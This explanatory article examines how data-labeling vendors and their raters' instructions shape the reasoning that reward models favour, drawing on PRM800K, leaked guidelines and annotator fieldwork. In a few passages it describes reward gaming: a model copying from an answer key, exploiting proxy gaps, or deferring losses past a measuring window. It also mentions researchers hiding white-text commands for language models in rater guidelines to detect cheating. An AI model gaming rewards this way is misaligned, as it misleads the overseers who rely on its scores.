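# How data-labeling companies influence which AI reasoning gets rewarded

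## What do data-labeling companies do, and how does their work reach a model's reasoning?

Data-labeling companies sell human judgments to AI developers. The industry grew out of simple annotation, such as outlining cars in photographs to train driving systems. Now, many of its workers grade or correct what a language model has written, or write a better version for the model to copy. The better-known sellers include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and GlobalLogic, and the buyers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

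Data-labeling companies, or *vendors*, pay *raters* to judge, correct or write material. Raters' contracts may call them annotators, tutors or experts. They work from *instructions* (also called guidelines), a document that sets out what to approve and what to reject.

Developers buy this work because of how language models learn. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue either a good argument or a bad one. Later training has to favor the good ones, so the model's answers need scores. Sometimes a program can score them by running the model's code or comparing its number with the known answer. A reward from an automatic check like this is called a *verifiable reward*, and it requires no human rater. Where no such check exists, or where the developer cares how the model reached its answer, the score is usually based, directly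 or indirectly, on a person's opinion.

### One judgment, from order to model

An OpenAI project shows most of the steps by which such an opinion reaches a model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set out to train a model to find the faulty line in a mathematical solution. They credit Scale AI's team and "the many data-labelers" with creating the data.

Labeling starts with a request from the developer. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to competition-style problems, and they wanted a person to mark the steps. An obviously botched solution teaches little, so they mostly sent out solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the best model they had so far for scoring solutions.

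To fill an order like this, a vendor recruits people who can do the mathematics, trains them on the instructions, loads the tasks into a queue, and sets pay and deadlines. One problem in the OpenAI project was to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The rater sees the problem, the correct answer, 14, and the model's solution, and marks each line of the solution positive, negative or neutral. The model lets the numerator be x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands that to 5x = 6x − 14. All of these lines are sound. Suppose the next line concludes that x = 7. The rater marks it negative and the task ends, because for most of the project the researchers wanted labels only up to the first mistake.

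On many projects, a more senior rater then reviews a share of the work. The OpenAI researchers checked their raters with *gold answers*, reference judgments settled in advance to test whether raters follow the instructions. They marked the bad steps in some solutions themselves, mixed those solutions in with the ordinary tasks, and removed raters whose quality dropped too far.

What came back was a dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The verdict on "x = 7" is one of those labels, so to speak, and on its own it would affect nothing beyond that line. It gains reach when the developer uses it to train a *reward model*, a model that learns from human judgments and then scores new outputs automatically. One that scores each step of a solution is a *process reward model*. After every step it estimates the probability that the step is correct, and Lightman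 and colleagues multiply these estimates to score the whole solution:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If the reward model gives 0.98 to each of the five sound lines above, the solution's score is about 0.90. If it then gives 0.05 to "x = 7", the score drops to about 0.045, so one bad line is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The reward model can apply what it learned from that line to millions of solutions that no rater will see.

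A developer can use the scores in two ways. It can sample many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. Or it can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Lightman and colleagues only sampled and selected answers, so their experiment traces the influence of labels only as far as the reward model. Reinforcement learning from such scores is common practice, but their experiment doesn't show how it affects a model's reasoning.

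Vendors also sell other products, which are used in training in slightly different ways. A *rubric* is a weighted list of criteria for grading an answer, usually applied by another model. The expert's opinion influences training through these criteria, and the developer may not need a separate reward model. A *reasoning trace* is a written record of the steps that lead to an answer. Models produce most traces as they work, but people also write them for a model to imitate. Some clients ask for *stumpers*, tasks that they accept only if a current model fails them.

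### Right answers from wrong steps

A program can check a final answer for almost nothing, but people are still paid to read the steps because a correct answer doesn't show that the method was sound. Suppose one solution simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and another crosses out the two sixes. Both get 1/4, but crossing out digits is not a valid method. For instance, it would turn 13/36, which is more than a third, into 1/6.

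*Outcome supervision* rewards a model only for its final answer, so the two solutions to 16/64 earn the same reward. *Process supervision* rewards individual steps, so it penalizes the crossing-out even though the answer is right. Given enough fractions, outcome supervision would penalize the crossing-out too, because that trick nearly always gives a wrong answer. But habits that mostly work on the training problems would remain. Lightman and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained with outcome supervision regularly reach correct answers through incorrect logic.

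"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports results that favor labeling the steps. Reward models chose among many sampled solutions to 500 problems held back from training, and the process reward model, which was trained on step labels, picked one with the correct answer 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent physics, calculus, chemistry and mathematics exams, which the underlying model could not have seen, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

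Those reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, though, so the difference between them may not come from the labels alone. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Human labels on that scale would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model in place of human raters. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of labels: a verdict on each step, a single verdict on the whole solution from the large reward model, or an automatic check of the final answer. Step verdicts worked best by a wide margin. More relevant here, the single verdict clearly beat the automatic check, even though both give one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute that gap to solutions like the crossed-out sixes, which the automatic check accepted and the large reward model was better at catching.

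In 2022, however, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics and found about the same final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues think the results differ because of scale, since in their data too a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. That seems plausible, and it means the accuracy advantage depends on buying a lot of labels.

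### Endorsement as a safety property

The argument so far is about accuracy. Some researchers want people to approve a model's steps for a reason that would apply even if doing so made no difference to accuracy.

*Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay by the nonprofit research lab Ought (2022), argues for training AI systems on how they reach decisions rather than on the results. One of its examples is an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train the system on business returns, so that it learns to favor whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after examining them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. A system trained on returns may find a way to raise the measured figure that no one wanted or understood, for example by pushing losses past the end of the measuring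 period. The supervisor approves decisions before anyone knows the result, so the approval has to rest on the reasons given. Ought adds that for long-range forecasts or policy decisions, there may be no outcome to train on for years.

Lightman and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of reasoning. They argue that a model rewarded for steps people approve should tend to write reasoning people can follow. This method, process supervision, also directly rewards the behavior the developer wants. A final answer is only a proxy for that behavior, and in the worst case a model learns to exploit the difference between the two. For these reasons, they call process supervision "inherently safer". They add that safety methods often make a model perform worse, a loss known as an *alignment tax*, but that process supervision improved performance in their experiments.

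Endorsement and correctness are different properties. A supervisor can be right to approve a careful plan that later fails through bad luck. A model that finds the answer key and copies from it will be correct every time, but hardly anyone reading its steps would accept them.

The argument is limited because human approval is also an imperfect stand-in for good reasoning. A tired rater can approve a well-written mistake, and a reward model trained on such approvals will learn to reward such mistakes. Raters also see only the written steps, which may not accurately show how the model got its answer. The evidence is also limited to mathematics, where most competent people agree on whether a line follows, and Lightman and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend beyond it. In law or medicine, whether a step is reasonable is much more often a matter of judgment, and qualified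 people may disagree.

So the safety argument depends on who approves the steps and whose rules they follow. Ought writes of "a human supervisor", and the OpenAI researchers write of a process "endorsed by humans". In a commercial project, those humans are contractors recruited by a vendor, who work quickly through a queue, following written instructions.

### The firms

Vendors organize their raters in a few ways. On a crowd platform, large numbers of people sign up online and take tasks as they appear. Scale AI runs two of these, Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge AI recruits through one called DataAnnotation. An outsourcing firm assembles managed teams that may work for a single client for months. GlobalLogic, an engineering-services company owned by Hitachi, has supplied such teams to rate the output of Google's AI products. An expert marketplace finds people with professional credentials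 and matches them to projects. Mercor is the largest company built on that model, though every big vendor now advertises experts and the categories overlap a good deal.

Scale AI has the most entangled ownership. Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% stake without voting rights. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, which *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) gives as the latest confirmed figure. Although Meta has no votes, its chief AI officer, Scale co-founder Alexandr Wang, still chairs Scale's board. Scale sells training data to Meta and has sold it to Meta's rivals.

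Scale is also moving away from the data business that made its name. When it appointed Francis deSouza as chief executive in July 2026, its arm that builds AI applications for companies was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In early December it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading AI labs, though a spokesperson quoted in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) said the company was still investing in that work.

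Surge AI is close to the opposite case. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 and built it without outside investors. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025), citing Forbes, reports that Surge took in $1.2 billion in 2024 and, by Chen's count, works with more than a million contractors. Quartz, also citing Forbes, puts Chen's share of the company at about 75% and its value at $24 billion, a 2025 estimate not based on a funding round. According to the investment firm Contrary Research, Surge has changed its product line each time AI research changed direction, which suggests that labs' needs have shaped what Surge sells at least as much as the reverse.

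Mercor has grown fastest. It began in 2023 as a recruiting tool, and on November 10, 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double that of a year earlier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of "more than five million experts in our network". *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta was also a customer until it suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring.

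*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) describes a financial document that reached the news site The Information. According to the article, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would be some $410 million over six months, or about $80 each if spread evenly over the five million people in its network, so most of them must have done little or no paid work in that time. The number of people whose judgments reach a model must therefore be far smaller than five million. Because Mercor depends on a handful of buyers for most of its revenue, it doesn't have much room to impose its own idea of good reasoning on them, whatever its size.

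Smaller vendors are also raising money. Snorkel AI, for example, raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

### Writing, interpreting and enforcing the rule

Deciding what counts as acceptable reasoning involves separate powers that different people can hold, so it is imprecise to call any of these firms the arbiter. In the OpenAI project, a positive label meant that a step was "correct and reasonable". If the model had skipped the algebra in the fraction problem, guessed that the numerator was 14, and confirmed that 14/35 equals 2/5, nothing it wrote would be false, but someone would still have to decide whether it was reasonable.

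Whoever put the word "reasonable" into the instructions had the power to write the rule. The word doesn't settle whether guessing and checking is acceptable, so whoever decides that has the power to interpret the rule. This may be the rater working alone, a reviewer who overrules the rater, or a project manager whose answer in a chat channel applies to everyone on the project. The power to enforce the rule belongs to whoever can reject labels that depart from that interpretation, remove people from the project, or refuse to accept the finished dataset.

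OpenAI seems to have kept most of these decisions for itself. Its researchers set the gold answers and used the results to decide which raters stayed. They also kept some of the interpretation, since raters could label an ambiguous step neutral and leave the researchers to decide later whether neutral counted for or against the solution. Scale's role is less clear. Lightman and colleagues thank its team but don't say who answered the raters' day-to-day questions. If Scale did, it could have settled what the rules meant even without writing any of them.

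## Who decides what the instructions say, the AI developer or the vendor?

In the few known cases where instructions cover reasoning, the developer appears to have written them. Vendors have written rules too, but the public ones cover safety and which websites raters may use. Most of these documents became public because a vendor accidentally left files open on the internet or someone leaked them to a journalist. Reporters then chose what to publish based on what would interest their readers, which favors a chatbot's rules on hate speech over rules about skipping steps in algebra. The published documents are therefore a poor guide to how often vendors write rules about reasoning.

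### Rules the developer wrote

The clearest case is OpenAI's project on mathematical solutions. OpenAI published the instructions along with the data, and it appears to have defined a good step itself rather than leaving the definition to Scale. The project is weak evidence about how commercial projects work now because it was done for research in 2023.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar division of labor for a kind of reasoning where right and wrong are less clear. The researchers, who wanted models to write better plans for open-ended research problems, decided what the raters would judge, and the vendor policed the raters. Each rater saw a researcher's goal, with its constraints and preferences, and chose between two AI-written plans. The researchers provided the guidelines and one example they had labeled themselves. After a rater in the pilot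 turned out to be using a language model, the researchers told the vendor to enforce a ban on language models. They also hid lines of white text in the guidelines that would act as commands to a language model if a rater pasted the task into one.

A leak from Scale AI is harder to interpret. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI out of Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes what the reporters found in 85 of them. At least seven were confidential manuals for work on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They described Bard's weaknesses, such as answering complex questions, and how raters should deal with them. Some files still carried Google's branding, which suggests that the manuals came from Google, although Scale may have rewritten them for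 its raters. A manual about complex questions could easily contain rules for judging an argument, but Ticong mentions none. The other files seem to concern tone. Meta's included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be, and one xAI project used 700 prompts to improve conversation. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing. None of the three clients commented.

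Meta certainly wrote "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that Reuters reviewed in August 2025. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the document is more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it. It defines what Meta's staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot when they build and train the company's AI products. The rules that Reuters quoted concern content, not how a chatbot should reach a conclusion. They cover hate speech, violent images, sexual material, and false statements, which a chatbot could write as long as it labeled them untrue.

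A developer can also let raters decide what the criteria mean, as Anthropic's researchers mostly did in 2022 while training a model to be "helpful" and "harmless." *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their reasons. The researchers wanted to test training techniques, so they saw no need to settle the definitions, and they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They chose raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and didn't screen them for agreement.

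Those researchers chose their raters themselves and hired most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Anthropic has since handed over much of this work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement about its 2024 model Claude 3 that outside data work platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. A developer that has someone else manage its raters may not see every document they receive.

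### Rules Surge AI wrote

In July 2025, reporters found two sets of Surge documents that anyone could open. The first was an 83-page file of safety guidelines, last updated on July 16, 2024. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that Surge gave the guidelines to contract workers who were training chatbots on sensitive topics. Under the guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could explain in general terms how *people* break into office buildings. It could never give medical advice. If a chatbot claimed that AI would take over the world, raters were to mark the claim as unrelated to safety.

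The introduction said that most of the changes let chatbots do more than "we allowed them to do before", which sounds like a company setting policy. It also warned raters that if they kept marking answers as unsafe when they personally thought the answers were fine, they might well be misreading the rules. This is unusual because raters were expected to use their own opinions to check whether they had understood Surge's.

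A Surge spokesperson told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The first claim seems inconsistent with an update only a year before the article, though an old document can be revised. The second claim matters more because, if it is true, the guidelines may never have affected a client's model. Inc. doesn't connect them to any particular model. Futurism concluded from Inc.'s report that the conscience of AI models "is outsourced", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

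Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's raters could and couldn't use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Price (2025) quotes the main findings in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge permitted more than 120 sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and banned others, including The New York Times and Reddit. beSpacific's longer extract, under the same title, includes the companies' replies. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known of it until that day. Surge declined to comment on who wrote it, but said that it took data security seriously and was looking into the matter.

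If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is the best evidence that a vendor can write a rule for a leading developer's project without the developer knowing. But Anthropic had a reason to distance itself from the rule, because many of the permitted sites restrict how others use their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic allowing it to train on their content.

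It is hard to tell how much the list affected reasoning. The project documents describe work to make Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. A list of permitted sources affects which evidence an answer can rest on, which is closer to reasoning than tone is. But the list would not stop a rater from arguing badly from the New England Journal of Medicine. Surge's reasons for the bans are unknown. It may have excluded The New York Times to avoid a legal dispute rather than because it distrusted the reporting.

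### When the instructions run out

Instructions never cover every case, so the people who answer raters' questions end up making rules. In *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide for people setting up projects, Mercor expects the instructions to be a "living document".

Under Mercor's system, a project can gain rules that nobody had in mind at the start, and the vendor has a say in them. Suppose a rater on a legal project asks whether a memo with the right conclusion is acceptable if it ignores the best counterargument. The rater enters the question in a shared spreadsheet called a clarification tracker, and the leads from the vendor and the customer discuss it and answer it. If the question keeps coming up, the answer goes into the list of frequently asked questions. The instructions get a new version number, and each finished task keeps a record of the version that applied to it.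 Without that record, Mercor warns, a client may penalize "mistakes that weren't mistakes when the data was produced".

Mercor's own samples include a rubric for grading general chatbot data. It has criteria for accuracy, relevance, completeness, grammar, clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone and inappropriate content, but none for how an answer reaches its conclusion. A separate list does ask for responses that are "logically structured". The omission from the rubric may just reflect the kind of project Mercor chose to illustrate.

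Raters also learn from worked examples, and an example can override the policy behind it. Meta's leaked standards included examples that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. After Reuters asked about them, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. But a contractor who read the document before then would have seen the examples, which Meta's lawyers had approved, and would probably have followed them. Mercor's guide also has faulty examples, though harmless ones. The good and bad examples of clear language in its sample style guide are identical. This is presumably a copying mistake, but a rater could not learn the difference from the guide and would have to ask someone.

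Vendors don't always explain the instructions when raters ask. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. One of them, a television producer the article calls Chris, said that when raters ask for guidance in a Mercor project's Slack channel, a manager replies with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." Chris objected that raters who use their judgment and get it wrong lose their jobs. Such a reply leaves raters to interpret the rules while the vendor still enforces them, so raters may learn what a rule means only by breaking it.

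Other workers, including lawyers and scientists, complained to Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. When Mercor restarted one large project at lower pay, it removed the help channels and provided no team leads, leaving thousands of people with no one to ask for help. That project involved tagging Instagram videos, which takes little reasoning. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job rather than project work, which doesn't really address the complaint about guidance.

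Some projects offer raters regular help. askhoma.pages.dev's *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater's first-person account, describes grading chatbot answers to questions such as whether someone's feelings were justified, and writing a justification for each grade. Raters could discuss difficult tasks in daily Zoom office hours. The project manager was a 22-year-old recent graduate who had hoped to go into investment banking. People can easily disagree about what counts as a good answer to such questions, and on this project the manager and team leaders were the people available to discuss those disagreements.

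Developers add to the confusion by changing what they want partway through a job. In the pattern Dzieza describes, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor for a batch of chemists' work. The job stops while the developer checks how the data affects the model. When it resumes, the developer wants something slightly different. Vendors get little notice of these changes, sometimes because the developer isn't sure what data it needs. A vendor's managers may therefore be interpreting a request that the developer hasn't finished thinking through.

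Instructions can also change before they reach the rater. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) is an interview study about data for systems that recognize their surroundings, such as those in self-driving cars. One participant said that instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators. The same person recalled guidelines that depended on which pedestrians were "relevant" but didn't strictly define the word, so annotators reached different answers. OpenAI's instructions use the word "reasonable", which leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

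### Inside the labeling firms

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who has done fieldwork inside labeling firms, has looked most closely at who settles such questions. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. Both companies labeled images, so the study has no direct evidence about written reasoning, but its findings about who has the final say are useful here.

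Elisabeth, a reviewer at the Buenos Aires company, said that when she can't answer an annotator's question, she asks the team leader. If the team leader doesn't know, the question goes to the quality assurance department and then to the client, whose answer is final. On an earlier project, she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client told the team that its work was all wrong, which she took to mean that she had been wrong all along.

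On one project, the company had to make its own rules because a potential client asked it to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a gas station but gave no categories. The annotators began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched. Several worried about not knowing what the client expected, and a quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most. Guessing made sense because the client was trying out several firms and planned to give a contract to the best one. As Miceli and colleagues put it, the team was asking what the client would want instead of what was in the video. So even when a vendor writes the rules, it may be trying to match what the client wants.

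Miceli and colleagues interpret all this through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of *symbolic power*, the authority to impose a meaning so that it seems natural. Most of the annotators they met thought the labels were obvious, even on a project that required sorting strangers' faces into seven ethnic groups. People who find a label obvious may simply agree with it. That explanation is surely right for a damaged car door, but it's much less convincing for the ethnicity of a stranger in a photograph, where there seems to be a strong case that the client imposed its own view.

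*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) drew on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from three online platforms in Venezuela and an Argentine company it calls Alamo. It found that clients mostly used instructions to impose their own ways of sorting data. Gonzalo, who labeled hate speech on one of the platforms, said that the examples in the instructions covered only basic cases. In other cases, Gonzalo had to interpret the context, knowing that the client would mark the work wrong if it disagreed. An engineer at a company that buys such data defined bad data, or "noise," as "what doesn't fit your guidelines." By that definition, a rater's work is noise even if the rater had a good reason to depart from the guidelines.

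Workers on the Venezuelan platforms couldn't send comments to the clients. Many also struggled with instructions in English, so they wrote guides for each other in Spanish, with translations, extra examples and tips on how to avoid a ban. Neither the client nor the vendor had approved these guides, but some workers presumably relied on them more than on the official instructions.

Alamo had a very different relationship with its largest client, an e-commerce corporation. The client had worked with Alamo for four years and spent a lot of time and money training Alamo's workers. It drafted the instructions together with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, and those managers then answered the workers' questions. So a vendor can help write the rules, at least when a big client stays long enough to trust it. Alamo still kept a record of the changes that clients requested, so that if one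 complained, it could prove that it had produced the data as instructed.

These findings may not carry over fully to the newer vendors. The company in Buenos Aires paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, to people with few other options. A lawyer or chemist working through Mercor may know more about the subject than anyone at the client, which should give them more influence over what the instructions mean. But Mercor's managers often refer to the buyer only as "the client", and raters on those projects can't easily guess what an unnamed company wants, let alone argue with it. Similar fieldwork inside an expert marketplace would be needed to find out whether the raters' expertise or the client's anonymity matters more.

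### The vendors' share

Vendors' clearest power is interpreting the rules. A client can overrule its vendor only on questions that reach it, and on a project with thousands of raters, most questions won't. A manager at the vendor settles those by answering in a chat channel or by leaving them unanswered.

Clients and vendors share the power to enforce the instructions. A client can refuse a dataset or drop the vendor, which is why Alamo kept its records. But the vendor decides which raters stay, usually out of the client's sight. Ticong reports that the files Scale left open included lists that sorted raters into "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and lists of people it had banned by mistake. If a vendor removes a rater who has a defensible but unusual view of what makes a good argument, the client may never learn that anyone disagreed.

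The evidence that vendors write the rules is weaker, especially for reasoning. No document that has come to light shows a vendor deciding on its own what counts as good reasoning in a developer's model. But interpreting the instructions can turn into writing them. Under the system Mercor recommends, an answer to one rater's question can become part of the next version of the instructions, and raters who join later will have no reason to think the developer didn't write it.

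## How can instructions for grading steps reward more than correctness?

Instructions reward more than correctness when they make raters reject a correct step. OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, a dataset of labeled mathematical solutions, required raters to mark a step bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, even if the step turned out to be right.

PRM800K is the best-documented case, but since 2023 researchers have found ways to label steps automatically. Developers now train models to reason mainly with verifiable rewards, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). But anyone who tells a person or a model how to grade reasoning still has to decide how to treat a step that is true but badly explained or pointless.

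### The tests for a good step

Raters labeled steps from solutions to 12,000 problems as "Great", "Okay" or "Bad". Lightman and colleagues call these labels positive, neutral and negative. A Great step had to pass four tests:

- It is correct, so nothing it states is wrong.
- It is verifiable. The rater can confirm it in about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator for simple arithmetic or a quick web search for a theorem.
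- It is appropriate, meaning that it fits the steps before it.
- It is insightful. A smart person might reasonably try it while solving the problem.

A step rated Okay was correct, checkable and appropriate but added nothing. It might repeat the problem or remark that the problem was hard. The Bad rating covered false steps, gibberish, and attempts that made no sense for the problem. It also covered true steps that a rater couldn't check without paper, and steps that relied on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick search.

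The 30-second test depends on the rater as well as the step. OpenAI allowed more time to raters who were rusty in an area such as trigonometry and told them to use their judgment, so two careful people could label the same step differently. OpenAI justified the test by saying that a step that needs paper "wasn't explained well enough". That is often fair, but it treats every difficult step as badly explained.

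Under the test for insight, raters could label a step in the wrong direction Great as long as it didn't lead to an obvious dead end, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. Lightman and colleagues also withheld reference solutions from the raters to avoid biasing them toward one path.

OpenAI defines the neutral label inconsistently. The main text of "Let's Verify Step by Step" uses it for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, while the paper's appendix and the instructions use it for sound steps that make no progress. Raters worked from the instructions, so the label probably has the second meaning in the data. Raters could mark steps the instructions didn't cover as "Unsure", though OpenAI asked them to do this sparingly. OpenAI planned to review those steps and update the instructions.

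One of OpenAI's examples asks for the last digit of 2^10000. A model might start by listing powers of 2, whose last digits run 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, 4, 8, 6. The first few lines are rated Great because they help reveal the pattern. If the list goes on, the model is stalling instead of observing that the digits repeat every four powers and that the answer is therefore 6. OpenAI told raters to switch from Great to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10 and let them choose the exact point. The later lines are still correct, but they get the lower rating because they no longer help solve the problem.

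Another example is the equation x² + x = 0. The model factors it into x(x + 1) = 0, which is rated good. It then writes that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. This step is also good, or perhaps only okay because it creates some confusion about the case x = 0. When the model then answers x = −1, the rater has to mark that line bad because the model never dealt with x = 0, even though the division was sound as stated. In a companion example, the model has to prove something about the solutions, apparently that they are all integers. If it adds that the remaining case, 0, is also an integer, the rating of its closing "QED" changes from bad to good. In both examples, the instructions require a complete argument as well as true lines, and few mathematicians would object to that.

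### From labels to a score

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the reward model's estimates for each step. This required a decision about neutral steps, which they counted as positive.

OpenAI's scoring counted neutral steps as positive, which erased the difference between Great and Okay. Raters were asked to separate insight from stalling, but this distinction had almost no effect on the final score, which depended on whether a step was Bad. Because true steps that were hard to check also counted as Bad, the scoring rewarded checkability much more than insight.

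An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model writes two correct proofs of the same result. The first has five steps, one of which a rater would need paper to check. The reward model gives that step 0.2 and the other four 0.95 each. The second has eight easy steps, which get 0.95 each.

$$0.2 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.16 \qquad\qquad 0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

The eight-step proof scores much higher, although both are correct and the five-step proof is shorter. A proof made only of easy steps could have 35 of them and still score higher than the five-step proof. Multiplying is slightly biased against solutions with more steps, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, but one low probability outweighs that bias. They also tried scoring each solution by its weakest step, which would give the five-step proof 0.2 and the eight-step proof 0.95, so the order would be the same. The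 five-step proof loses under either formula because of how raters label hard steps.

Explaining the hard step in the five-step proof as three easy ones could fix this. The proof would then have seven steps and score about 0.70, which would put it ahead. So the rule mostly penalizes missing explanation, not unusual methods. The exception is a step that no one can break into 30-second pieces, such as an appeal to a theorem that takes an hour to look up and understand.

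It is hard to tell how often raters rejected true steps for being difficult to check, because the published ratings are only +1, 0 or −1. A −1 could mean that the step was false or that checking it required paper. Because raters mostly stopped at the first bad step, a true but difficult step rejected before the real mistake would be recorded as the place where the solution went wrong. In the project's main phase, only about 13% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, and raters could see the correct answer from the start. They usually had good reason to expect a mistake, which may have made them quicker to reject a step they didn't understand.

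### What the test could detect

The process reward model reached 78.2% when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions to each test problem. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman and colleagues report 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The other ways of counting neutral steps and combining probabilities gave between 77.4% and 77.8%, so it made little difference on this test whether the score took account of insight.

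A program graded each chosen solution only by its final answer, so the test could not show whether the reward model was biased against valid but unusual methods. Suppose 40 of the solutions to a problem are correct, 39 by the textbook method and one by an unusual shortcut. A reward model that would never choose the shortcut can still get full marks. The bias would lower its score only on problems where only the shortcut worked.

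This kind of test has a second weakness, because a reward model that tolerates flawed steps can still do well when only the answer counts. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points this out and recommends also testing judgments of individual steps. That would catch the tolerance for flawed steps, but it would reveal a bias against unusual methods only if someone deliberately included unusual correct steps.

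Lightman and colleagues give examples in which the reward model approved surprising solutions. One simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, a problem that the underlying model solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. In another, the underlying model looks for a number t for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, partly by trying values. The reward model accepted this, so it didn't reject all guessing and checking. But the researchers chose these examples by hand, and a solution that the model rarely finds isn't necessarily unconventional. The trigonometric solution uses textbook identities in an order that is hard to find.

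The reward model also approved false steps that looked ordinary. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back to hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The reward model approved a step that counted five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one for each color. There are ten ways, because Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him, so the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

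Such mistakes are common. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), several kinds of process reward model give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. The paper attributes this partly to the training data, because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error. In PRM800K, about 73% of the labeled steps are correct. A reward model trained mostly on approved steps will tend to approve, especially when a step looks like the ones raters accepted. It could therefore score a familiar false step higher than an unfamiliar true one, although no one seems to have tested this directly.

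### Whether unusual methods disappear

Recent models do seem to know fewer methods than their accuracy suggests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four leading models of early 2026 a set of 80 competition problems and asked for as many different solutions as possible. One problem is to count the towers of 8 cubes that a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. The obvious method takes each color in turn as the one left over and adds the three counts, 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A neater method puts the leftover cube on top. Every tower of 8 then corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all 9 cubes, and a single formula gives the total:

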